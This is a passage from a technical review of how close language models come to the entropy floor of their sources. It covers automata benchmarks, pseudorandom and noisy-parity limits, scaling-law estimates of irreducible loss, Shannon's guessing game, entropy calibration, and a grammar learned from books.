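The LSTM went from the best of the three predictors to the worst. The later text still contains the old statements that LSTMs perform best and fail by at most 5 per cent, which contradict its new results. In the 2022 version, the 50 per cent figure applies to LSTMs even at their best size.

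Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the new LSTM results to overfitting. This is partly plausible, since the largest LSTMs had about 60,000 weights and only 2,500 training symbols, while the largest reservoirs had only 62 trained weights. But a shortfall of 50 per cent means at most half of the predictions were correct. Always guessing the more common symbol would do at least as well in the long run, and a strong enough penalty on the weights should reduce an LSTM to roughly that strategy. The worst cases therefore look more like failed training than a shortage of data.

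Accuracy is also a poor substitute for the gap. In state A of the Even Process, any guess is right half the time, and in state B the right guess is always 1. The best possible accuracy is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. Always guessing 1 is also right two thirds of the time, so accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned that the 1s come in pairs. The gap can, because it is 0.252 bits for a model that knows only the symbol frequencies.

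Marzen and Crutchfield also compare the networks with a Bayesian learner that infers the automaton itself. They did not run it on these sequences, but they cite earlier work in which it found the correct automaton almost every time with orders of magnitude less data. The comparison mostly shows the value of prior knowledge, since the Bayesian learner assumes that the source is an automaton and the LSTM does not. A four-state binary automaton has at most four free probabilities once its layout is known, so the benchmark for 2,500 symbols is 4/5,000 = 0.0008 nats. With 25 symbols it would be about 0.08 nats, a substantial gap. A learner with that gap can still have almost perfect accuracy, because it only has to know which symbol is more likely in each state.

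### Larger automata and local predictability

Borenstein and colleagues measured the KL divergence directly. They sampled 20,000 strings from each of 2,100 random automata with up to 16 states, trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and transformers, and looked for properties of the automata that predict the divergence. The strongest predictors were the rank R and the mean string length. Part of the length effect follows automatically from measuring the divergence per string rather than per symbol. An automaton of high rank has many distinct distributions to learn, so it also needs more data, and the effect of rank therefore does not prove that the networks were too small.

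Someya and colleagues used the 225 automata described earlier to test whether local predictability explains the gap between a model and the floor. They measured the gap as the divergence divided by length, and local predictability as m-local entropy, the entropy of the next symbol given the m − 1 symbols before it. This entropy is the floor for a model that sees only those m − 1 symbols. Within each of nine combinations of alphabet size and number of states, they correlated the 3-local entropy of 25 automata with the gap. The correlations averaged 0.71 for the transformer, ranging from 0.37 to 0.86, and 0.39 for the LSTM, ranging from 0.12 to 0.70.

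The evidence is much stronger for the transformer than for the LSTM. With 25 automata, a correlation below about 0.40 could easily arise by chance. Eight of the transformer's nine correlations are above this level, but only four of the LSTM's clearly are. Even these counts overstate the evidence, because each group of 25 contains only five layouts, with five sets of weights each. In the experiment with reordered English, where overall entropy was constant, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in loss for both architectures.

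A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap for a learner that already knows the automaton's layout. The largest automata have about 2,000 free probabilities, so an efficient learner would need 100,000 symbols to come within 0.01 nats of the floor. 20,000 strings supply that many if they average at least four symbols plus the end marker. The networks, however, also had to discover the states. Someya and colleagues found larger gaps for transformers than for LSTMs, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer's layers had about 28 million weights and the LSTM's about 2 million.

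*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* criticises both studies for relying on correlations between automata. Changing an automaton's probabilities changes several things at once. In the paper's main example, the automaton chooses at the start between strings made only of a's and strings with an odd number of b's. If strings with b's are rare, a model may do badly on them because it has seen few examples, because the lengths of the training strings have also changed, or because counting modulo 2 is hard for its architecture.

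The paper addresses this by fixing the number of examples directly. Its algorithm replaces each transition probability with a list of the probabilities that a target transition has been used zero times, once, twice and so on. Passing through the target shifts the list by one place. Combining the lists along all paths gives the distribution of counts, from which the experimenter can sample a training set with exactly N uses of the target. In large random automata, the relationship between examples and performance found with this method even had the opposite sign from the simple correlation.

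On the odd-number language, the transformer's divergence levelled off as the number of examples grew, while the LSTM's kept falling, to about a tenth of the transformer's. More data therefore would not have closed the transformer's gap, so the possible causes are its architecture and its training. Starting a transformer at hand-written weights that solve the task, if such weights exist for that size, would distinguish between the two.

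### A transformer against the best possible learner

If the source's parameters change with every sequence, the floor includes the extra loss from having to infer them. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) separate this loss from a transformer's own error by comparing the transformer with the ideal Bayesian predictor for its training sources.

In the hardest case, each of the 16 symbols stands for a pair made up of one symbol from a two-symbol chain and one from an eight-symbol chain. The assignment of symbols to pairs is random, hidden and different in every sequence. The table gives the excess over the source's entropy after 1,024 symbols.

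| Predictor | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, treating the source as one 16-symbol chain | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian, knowing that symbols stand for pairs | 0.038 |

The efficient-learner benchmark comes close to the last figure. The two small chains have 2 + 56 = 58 free parameters, so the benchmark gives 58/2,048 nats, or 0.041 bits. For the 16-symbol chain, it gives 240/2,048 nats, or 0.169 bits. This is well above the exact 0.124 bits because 64 examples per row are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

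Almost all of the eight-layer models' excess therefore comes from having to learn a new source, and only about 0.002 bits is their own error. The two-layer models have an error of about 0.1 bits and perform as if they had not detected the pairs. As Feder and Urbanke acknowledge, the experiment does not establish the cause of this difference, because the larger models also received four times as many training sequences and a different training schedule.

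They also tested what happens when the test source is outside the family seen in training. They trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs (U, V) of eight-symbol chains, this time with a fixed assignment, and then shuffled the 64 labels in the test sequences. A predictor that still assumes two independent chains can never fit such a source. Its excess loss approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

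where U′ and V′ are the next values under the old assignment. In one setting, the ideal predictor for the training family had an excess of 2.299 bits after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer had 2.309. The transformer had enough context to learn more about the shuffled source, but its training had taught it to look for the wrong structure. A gap this large would be misleading as a measure of how well training worked, since the transformer was within 0.01 bits of the predictor that training is supposed to produce.

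### Floors that no practical predictor can reach

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a source picks a new 128-bit seed for each sequence and uses a secure generator to expand it into a million bits. The seed determines every bit of the sequence, so the source's entropy is at most 128 bits per sequence, or 0.000128 bits per symbol.

The ideal predictor keeps a list of all 2¹²⁸ seeds and crosses out those that disagree with the bits so far. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds. After roughly 128 bits only one is left, and every later bit is certain. But a computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need about 10 trillion years to go through the list. Any practical predictor has to treat each bit as a coin toss, so its cross-entropy is about 1 bit per symbol and its gap is about 0.9999 bits.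 A larger network or more training sequences would not help, because the search for a new seed would still be infeasible.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of entropy that accounts for computation. It uses the program that, among all those that run within a time limit, minimises the sum of its own length and its expected loss on the data. The expected loss of this program is the time-bounded entropy, and its length is the epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn. If a generator stretches k bits to n, and polynomial-time tests can distinguish its output from true randomness with an advantage of at most ε, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits, while the ordinary entropy is only k. The epiplexity is close to a constant, because the best program within the time limit simply gives each bit a probability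 of one half. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe.

Strictly speaking, the same problem affects every synthetic source in the earlier sections, because computers normally draw random symbols from a seeded generator. The true entropy of the training data is then at most the entropy of the seed. The calculated entropy is still the right one to subtract as long as no model can exploit the generator.

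Finzi and colleagues show how much computation a search can take using Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of binary cells based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They applied the rule four times to 32 random cells, hid h of the starting cells, and trained a transformer to predict the result from the rest. The loss converged to h bits, as it should if the only uncertainty is about the hidden cells. But the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with a network that tries all 2ʰ possibilities. In another test, with eight updates, a transformer's loss reached the floor when the starting row came before the result. When the order was reversed, the loss stayed above it, although the total entropy is the same in both directions.

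Their other Rule 30 experiment needs a different explanation. They applied the rule 48 times to 64 cells and gave the model the complete starting row, so the floor was exactly zero, but the loss did not fall. The output can be computed exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries, although Finzi and colleagues describe it as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. The model more likely failed because the 48 updates have to happen one after another. The paper on hidden Markov sources above cites a proof that transformers with fixed depth and limited precision cannot carry out some computations that need many sequential steps. The result is therefore better evidence about the transformer and its training than about the limits of practical prediction.

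A source can also be easy to predict for anyone who knows it but infeasible to learn from examples. Suppose a source emits 1,000 random bits, then one more that shows whether a secret subset of the 1,000 contains an odd number of 1s. With probability 0.1, the source flips this last bit. A deterministic automaton with about 2,000 states can generate such blocks, since it only has to track its position and whether the count so far is odd. Knowing the subset reduces the cross-entropy on the last bit from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gap of 0.531 bits per block.

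Each block reveals at most 0.531 bits about the subset, so identifying it takes at least about 1,900 blocks (1,000/0.531), and in principle not many more should be enough. If the source never flipped the last bit, linear algebra would find the subset quickly. With the flips, the problem becomes learning noisy parity, which computer scientists widely believe to be infeasible at large sizes. One simple method is to pick 1,000 blocks, assume none has a flipped bit and solve the equations, but this would need about 10⁴⁶ attempts on average. Faster methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

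An algorithm that could efficiently learn every deterministic automaton from its output would also solve noisy parity, so probably no such algorithm exists. The efficient-learner benchmark avoids this problem only because it assumes the layout of the states is known. For the four-state binary automata in Marzen and Crutchfield's experiment, a learner can try all 1,338 layouts.

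## Estimating the floor when the source is unknown

Nobody has the probabilities behind English text, so researchers have to infer its entropy from the losses of imperfect models. The usual method is to train models of increasing size and fit the formula

loss = E + A/N^a

Here N is the number of parameters, and A, a and E are constants chosen to fit the measured losses. The same formula works if N is instead the amount of training data. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving E, the irreducible loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, following the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. This is correct only if the formula holds far beyond the largest model tested and an infinitely large model of the same kind would have no gap.

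Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 million parameters have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25 nats. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction, which here is one half. The remaining reductions are 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, adding up to 0.25, so the estimate of E is 2.00 nats. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the losses. If the third loss were 2.27 instead of 2.25, the estimate would be 2.07.

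Leaving E out of the fit distorts the exponent a. In the example, the excess over E halves with each tenfold increase in size, so a is log₁₀ 2 = 0.30. A pure power law through the smallest and largest models has an exponent of only 0.06.

A known source shows what happens when the fitted formula has the wrong shape. For the Even Process, where 1s come in pairs, the exact floors for windows of 2, 4 and 8 symbols are 0.792, 0.730 and 0.682 bits. A curve of the form E + A/N^a, with N as the window length, passes through all three points and gives E = 0.541 bits, but the true entropy rate is 0.667 bits. The estimate is too low because the excess over the entropy rate falls exponentially with window length, not as a power law. A window of 16 symbols would reveal the error, since the curve predicts 0.647 bits and the exact floor is 0.668. The error would be harder to spot with noisy losses from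 a narrow range of sizes.

### From random walks to web text

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the formula to transformers trained on a series of sources, from random walks to real text. The simplest sources were random walks on graphs in which each pair of nodes had the same small probability of being linked, and each step went to a neighbouring node chosen with equal probability. They then built a Markov chain from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by counting which token follows which. They kept only pairs that occurred more than five times, about 33 million distinct pairs. For more complex sources, they sampled text from transformers with one, two and four layers that they had trained on the same pages. The last source was the web text itself.

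For every combination of model size and data size, they tried 14 learning rates with three random starts each and kept the best test loss. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers. The entropies of the walks are exact averages for random graphs of the given size and density, and the other entropies are the paper's fitted floors.

| Source | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Entropy (nats per token) |
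|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | 0.67 | 0.68 | 2.35, calculated |
| Walk, 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | 1.03 | 0.75 | 2.60, calculated |
| Walk, 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | 2.44 | 1.36 | 4.39, calculated |
| Token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40, fitted |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04, fitted |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81, fitted |
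| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3.18, fitted |

The loss of models trained on the random walks followed a power law in both model size and amount of data, even though the walks have no power-law structure. All nodes have roughly similar numbers of links, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. Many theories trace power laws in a model's loss to power laws in its training data, such as the frequencies of words, but this result shows that power laws in the data cannot be necessary.

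The power law in data is less surprising than the one in model size. A learner that simply counts transitions on the 8,192-node graph has an expected gap of about 49,000/D nats after D tokens, by the efficient-learner benchmark of the previous section, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent was 0.75, so they improved more slowly than simple counting would. The power law in model size has no such simple explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to train, since they reach a lower loss in the same number of steps, and that a perfect search over training methods might remove the power law.

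They tested the power laws against exponential curves. For data, they state that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case, but their reported errors for individual sources give ratios from about 6 to almost 400. The power law fits better each time, though an exponential is a fairly weak alternative.

The exponent for model size clearly falls from token pairs to generated text, but the results only partly support their description of a steady fall as the source becomes more like language. In the same training setup, web text and two-layer text both have an exponent of 0.50. Web text has a lower exponent, 0.35, only in experiments that scale the weights and learning rates differently and use a longer context.

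Their warning about leaving out E is well supported. For six models from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes, omitting E cut the fitted exponent almost in half and raised the squared error nearly tenfold. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that lowering the assumed E reduced every fitted exponent for models trained on text and images. An error in the floor therefore also distorts predictions of how much a larger model would help.

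### Fitted floors against exact ones

The random walks allow a direct test of whether E equals the entropy. On the 8,192-node graph, the fits to the data curves have a typical error of about 0.0003 nats, so even a small difference between the fitted floor and the exact entropy of 2.60 nats should be visible. The appendix uses the exact entropy in a formula for the loss of a counting learner, but the text never compares it with the fitted floors.

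The token-pair chain would be an even more useful test, because its probabilities are as uneven as those of real language. Computing its exact entropy takes one pass through the table of 33 million pairs. Barkeshli and colleagues note that such an entropy can be computed, but report only the fitted value, 5.40 nats.

Averaging −log P over sequences sampled from a transformer estimates the entropy of its text, as with any neural source, because the transformer can calculate each sequence's probability directly. The number of samples needed depends on the variance of −log P. The paper says that computing the entropy is not feasible because the number of samples would have to grow exponentially with sequence length. This is true of a method that estimates each sequence's probability by counting how often it appears.

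One can calculate in advance how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step is between 0 and ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats, and so is its average along a sequence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 86,000 sampled sequences are enough to bring the estimate within 0.05 nats per token of the true value with 95 per cent probability, however long the sequences are. In practice, far fewer should be enough. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* uses 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens to estimate the entropy of models with as many as 72 billion parameters.

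The comparison is exact only if the student has the same context as the source. Suppose the source generates a long text and the experimenter cuts it into training windows of 50 tokens. The source generated the first token of each window using the tokens before it, but the student has to predict it without them. The student's floor is then above the source's average negative log-probability. If the missing context raises the floor by 3 nats on the first token alone, the average over the window rises by 0.06 nats. Starting every window at the beginning of a generated sequence avoids the problem. The paper says only that the sequences were sampled at temperature 1, so it is unclear which case applies.

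Exact entropies would also show what the fitted floors measure. Two-layer students gave nearly identical results on text from the two-layer and four-layer sources. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer transformer can't capture the difference between these sources. If so, the extrapolated loss on the four-layer text is the best loss a two-layer transformer can reach, and the entropy of the text may be lower. Making the students wider would not reveal any such gap, since they would still have two layers.

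Their rule for choosing E adds two further errors. They fitted a separate floor for each model size and each amount of data, then took the smallest. A floor fitted at a fixed amount of data is too high, because even an infinitely large model would lack data. Choosing the smallest of several noisy estimates pulls the result down, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### Shannon's guessing game

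Shannon made the first well-known estimate for English in 1951. He showed a reader some text and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. Anyone who could reproduce the reader's guesses exactly could recover the text from the number of guesses each letter took. The entropy of these counts is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. A second formula gives a lower bound if the reader guesses in the best possible order.

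The two-symbol chain shows how wide these bounds can be. A perfect guesser is right the first time with probability 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6. The upper bound is the entropy of a 5/6 to 1/6 split, or 0.650 bits. The lower bound for two symbols is twice the share of wrong first guesses, or 0.333 bits. The true entropy rate is 0.558 bits. The bounds are loose because a guess count does not record how sure the guesser was. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) points out that asking people to bet instead of guess gives tighter bounds. For this chain, a perfect bettor would recover the exact rate.

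Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.75 bits for 27 equally likely characters (26 letters and a space). He thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a decline proportional to the inverse square root of the number of preceding characters. If that decline continued forever, the entropy rate of English would be zero.

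A language model can play the game with far more context. Scheibner and colleagues measured the loss of four models on web pages and found that it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's rule would suggest. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss on poetry was higher and seemed to reach a plateau.

They conclude that characters thousands of positions apart depend on each other directly. The falling loss alone doesn't prove this, because the loss is only an upper bound on the entropy at each context length. A better model might get from 1,000 characters the same information that these models get only from 10,000. They also found small correlations between distant characters by counting pairs, without using a model, but they acknowledge that correlations can extend further than direct dependence.

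If the floor keeps falling as context grows, any figure for the entropy of English needs a context length. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) therefore treats the rate at which the floor falls as a property of the language. It estimates this rate from trained models' losses at different context lengths, where each loss is an upper bound on the entropy at that length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws for models from Hilberg's hypothesis, under explicit assumptions about vocabulary growth and entropy.

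### Upper bounds from the best models

Apart from sampling error, any model's loss on new text is an upper bound on the entropy, so the lowest loss across many models gives the tightest bound. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used this method on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and obtained 0.71 bits per byte. They compare differences between models with this figure, so a divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about a seventh of the text's estimated entropy.

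Kishino and colleagues correctly call 0.71 an upper bound. The true value may be well below it, because the passages average only 972 bytes and give the models little context. Some of the models they study were trained on the Pile. If a model has memorised part of the test passages, its loss can be too low to serve as an upper bound.

Larger models have already produced lower figures. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, quote 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, both on excerpts from the Pile. The table's conversions from loss per token use assumed ratios of 3 to 4 characters per token for the fiction and 4 to 5 for FineWeb-Edu, and count a byte of English as one character.

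| Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English | Shannon's guessing game | About 1 |
| Reddit fiction | Loss of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92–1.23 |
| Pile passages | Lowest loss across models | 0.71 |
| Pile excerpts | Loss of Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Extrapolation from small transformers | 0.92–1.15 |
| Web pages from August 2026 | Extrapolation from public models | 0.38–0.48 |

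The fiction figure is from *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a measurement of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories. The paper also reports that children's stories are more predictable than fiction and that poetry is less predictable. Part of the spread in the table therefore comes from real differences between kinds of text.

Zhong and colleagues offer what looks like independent support for their figure. They model a text as dividing randomly into sections, then smaller chunks, then single tokens. With at most four chunks per division, the model has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, and its chunk sizes resemble those in real stories. But real divisions may be much less random, which would put their entropy below 2.5 nats. The close match is suggestive, but it does not set a lower limit on the entropy of the stories.

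Barkeshli and colleagues extrapolated a loss floor of 3.18 nats for FineWeb-Edu, about twice the loss that Llama 3.1 has already reached on the Pile. The texts differ, but much of the gap probably arises because their models had at most four layers and 100 tokens of context. The 3.18 nats is better read as a floor for that kind of model than as the entropy of web text.

### Fitted values that move

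Fitted floors also depend on the choice of formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, then fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula, which adds a data term B/D^b to the formula above, gave an irreducible loss of 0.219. The Farseer formula, in which the effect of more data depends on the model's size, gave zero.

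Both fit the 117 runs well, with average errors of 1.03 per cent for Chinchilla and 0.82 per cent for Farseer. In a larger test run, the measured loss was 0.2538, while Farseer predicted 0.2535 and Chinchilla 0.2623. The measured loss is 0.035 above Chinchilla's floor and 0.254 above Farseer's, a gap seven times as large. Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no limit to improvement. An entropy of zero would mean that the context completely determines what a programmer writes next, including the names of variables, which is hard to believe. Farseer's better prediction shows that it works slightly beyond the fitted range, but is little evidence of how infinitely large models would perform.

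Barkeshli and colleagues' fits show a similar sensitivity. Fitted to their two-layer transformers with 100 tokens of context, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of 2.80 nats for web text, compared with their proxy of 3.18. In that fit, the data term is still 0.19 nats at 10 billion tokens, roughly the size of their corpus, so the floor depends heavily on how the loss would fall with more data than they had. The same formula gives 1.82 nats on DeepMind's original Chinchilla results. That experiment used different text, longer contexts and a different tokeniser, so the three numbers do not estimate the same quantity.

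The training data can also shift the fitted floor. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of about 700 training runs, E varied with the mixture of web text and machine-written text. It was lowest for a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text. Because the entropy of a test text cannot depend on a model's training data, at least some of these differences must come from a lasting mismatch between the training data and the test text, or from the fit.

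The meaning of E also depends on what the loss is plotted against. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) fits the loss over the course of training, separately for eight model sizes, and finds lower floors for larger models. Each floor is the loss that one model approaches with longer training, so it includes the loss from whatever that model can never learn.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, are more open about the uncertainty. They tested 77 public models and 98 small character-level models on web pages from August 2026, which the older public models could not have seen in training. They used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for their main results and repeated the fits for floors from 0.260 to 0.334. The highest floor is 28 per cent above the lowest, and their estimates of how much each model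 still has to learn depend on which floor they use.

### Entropy calibration

In 2019, Braverman and colleagues introduced entropy calibration, a check on a model that requires neither the source's entropy nor an extrapolation. If the model matches the source exactly, the entropy of its output must equal its loss on real text, since both equal the entropy of the source. The check uses the model's own probabilities, whereas generative perplexity uses those of a separate model.

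For the two-symbol chain, we can compare the result with the true gap:

| Model | Loss on the source (bits) | Own entropy (bits) | Difference (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol frequencies only | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.093 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9 after a 0 | 0.602 | 0.801 | +0.200 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 in place of 0.9 after a 0 | 0.582 | 0.351 | −0.231 | 0.025 |

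A difference proves that the model is wrong, and its sign shows whether the output is too random or too predictable. But the size of the difference is a poor guide to the size of the gap. For example, the frequency-only model has the largest gap in the table but a difference of zero.

Braverman and colleagues found that all four language models they tested produced text that was too random. They express both quantities as perplexities:

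| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity of its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The entropy of GPT-2's output was 0.95 nats per token higher than its loss on real text. The entropy started near the correct level and rose as the text grew longer. This is likely because a model trains on human text but has to continue its own, so early mistakes put it in unfamiliar contexts where it makes more mistakes.

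They also prove an upper limit on the difference for a given gap, once the model is adjusted slightly to prevent extremely low probabilities. The limit grows with the square root of the text's length. For a gap of 0.01 nats per token, 100 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 15 nats per token, more than the 10.8 nats of completely random output. A small gap therefore guarantees almost nothing about long generated texts. The same result can be used to calculate a minimum gap from a measured difference, but that minimum is tiny. For texts of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2's difference of 0.95 nats would imply a gap of at least 0.000004 nats.

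The 2025 paper on entropy calibration tested whether larger models are better calibrated. Models from four families continued a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution from its first 128 tokens. For stories and programming solutions, they also received the prompt. The models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from one position to the next, while their entropy on the text they generated rose.

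Increasing model size reduced the error very little on ordinary text. For Llama 2 and Pythia, the error on Wikipedia and stories hardly changed with size. For the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.13, so a tenfold reduction would require a model about 50 million times larger. On code, the exponent for the newer families was about −0.35, so the same reduction would require a model about 700 times larger. The paper links this difference to rare tokens, which are more common in ordinary text than in code and can disrupt whatever follows. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

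The same models can look well calibrated when they only predict the next token of human text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public models to correct any systematic over- or underconfidence, the loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. In Scheibner and colleagues' experiment, the average entropy of the predictions closely matched the loss at long contexts for three of the four models. Neither result shows that the models are close to the floor, since a model that used only token frequencies would pass the same tests.

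Lowering the temperature reduces the excess entropy of generated text, but it raises the loss on human text. Training a model to follow instructions has the same two effects, and the 2025 paper found that the largest instruction-tuned models produced text with too little entropy. Braverman and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their method raises the probability of each whole sequence to the same power and rescales the results, which makes the entropy match the loss without increasing the loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence. The 2025 paper replaces that sum with a predictor of the entropy that would follow each candidate token. It proves that the method works if the predictor is accurate, but describes the procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

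## What synthetic results say about models of real language

Researchers can only extrapolate the lowest cross-entropy a model could reach on real text. The sources for which they know this minimum exactly produce text that looks little like real language. Jumelet and Zuidema tried to make such a source more realistic by learning its grammar from books. Their grammar is probably the most language-like source for which the minimum can still be computed.

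### A grammar learned from books

Jumelet and Zuidema started with 500,000 sentences from a corpus of books, which a parser had broken into phrases. Counting the phrases gives an ordinary but coarse PCFG. A rule that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, for example, cannot make dogs more likely to bark than cats. They therefore used a method that repeatedly splits each nonterminal into subtypes and merges subtypes back together when splitting them barely improved the fit. Five rounds turned 96 nonterminals into 718. The finished grammar had 54,497 words and about 2.5 million rules.

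From this grammar they generated 7.5 million training sentences (about 97 million tokens) and trained five small models with 9.5 to 15.6 million parameters. They computed the left-to-right floor with Stolcke's method and the masked floor with the inside–outside formula described earlier.

Suppose that, given the rest of a sentence, a blank is a common noun with probability 0.7 and a name with probability 0.3. If a common noun is "dog" with probability 0.002 and a name is "dog" with probability 0.0001, the masked formula gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00143.

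The gap in nats is the logarithm of the model's perplexity divided by the floor's:

| Task | Model design | Perplexity | Floor | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | GPT-2 | 192.8 | 183.1 | 0.052 |
| Left to right | OPT | 194.2 | 183.1 | 0.059 |
| Masked | DeBERTa | 71.1 | 63.9 | 0.107 |
| Masked | RoBERTa | 71.8 | 63.9 | 0.117 |
| Masked | BERT | 71.9 | 63.9 | 0.118 |

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that left-to-right models get closer to their optimum than masked models do. But the models made only one pass through the data, and a BERT-style model usually learns from only about 15 per cent of the tokens in each pass, so the masked models may simply have had less training. Larger masked models, with up to 20 layers, were still improving.

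The left-to-right floor is also less certain than the table suggests, because it is estimated from only 1,100 tokens. If surprisal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about 2.5 nats, the standard error of the floor is 2.5/√1,100 = 0.075 nats, which is larger than the gap. The comparison is much more precise if the models' perplexities cover the same 1,100 tokens, because most of the sampling error then cancels. The GPT-2 model's log-probabilities account for 97 per cent of the variation in the grammar's, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.43 nats, and the mean difference has a standard error of 0.013 nats. The paper does not make clear which tokens the models' perplexities cover.

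Another problem is that Jumelet and Zuidema kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens, but the formulas use the unrestricted grammar's probabilities. If half of the sentences the grammar generates are in this range, each remaining sentence is twice as likely as the formulas imply. The true left-to-right floor would then be lower by ln 2 = 0.69 nats per sentence, or 0.053 nats per token at the average length of 13 tokens, which would double the gap.

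The comparison with real text does not depend on such small differences. Jumelet and Zuidema trained the GPT-2 and DeBERTa designs on the original 500,000 book sentences and got perplexities of 115.0 and 41.1. These are below the synthetic floors by 0.465 and 0.441 nats per token, even though the models had only a fifteenth as many training sentences. Since a loss is an upper bound on entropy, the original sentences must be at least this much more predictable than the grammar's. Some of the difference may arise because the book sentences tend to be longer and so provide more context. But the grammar clearly lost much of what makes English predictable, and the difference is about nine times as large as the left-to-right gap that the grammar was meant to measure.

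Comparing how word frequency falls with rank, a common check of naturalness, would not have detected this. In both the books and the generated sentences, frequency follows a power law with an exponent of 1.12. Counts of longer word sequences, however, showed that the grammar had weakened the links between particular words.

### Conclusions that do not depend on resemblance

A synthetic source can refute a general claim even if it differs from English, because one counterexample is enough. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks refute the claim that a model's loss follows a power law only if its training data does.

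A known source can also expose a faulty metric. If a metric is supposed to measure closeness to a source, nothing should score better than the source's own output. The source-scored loss fails this test, since a generator that prints only 0s scores better than the two-symbol chain's own output. The same check is impossible on real text, because the source isn't available to generate a reference sample.

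Finally, an experimenter can isolate a cause by replacing one part of a system with an exact calculation. For example, researchers traced LLaDA's loss of variety to its rule for choosing positions by using exact probabilities in place of a trained network.

Jumelet and Zuidema had a similar use in mind for interpretability methods, which are used to find linguistic rules inside a model. If such a method finds no trace of a rule in a model of English, the method may have failed, the model may not have learned the rule, or the rule may not be needed. When the text comes from a known grammar, the researcher at least knows which rules generated it. Jumelet and Zuidema trained a simple classifier to identify each word's grammatical category from a masked model's internal activations, and it was right about 90 per cent of the time. It did worse on words where the model's predictions were further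 from the grammar's. They infer that a competent model has to represent grammatical categories, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this, because some words may be hard for both the model and the classifier.

### The argument for transfer

More ambitious conclusions, such as that one architecture will model English better than another, need an argument with at least five premises:

1. The source contains the difficulties that matter in real language.
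2. Architectures that do better on the source also do better on language.
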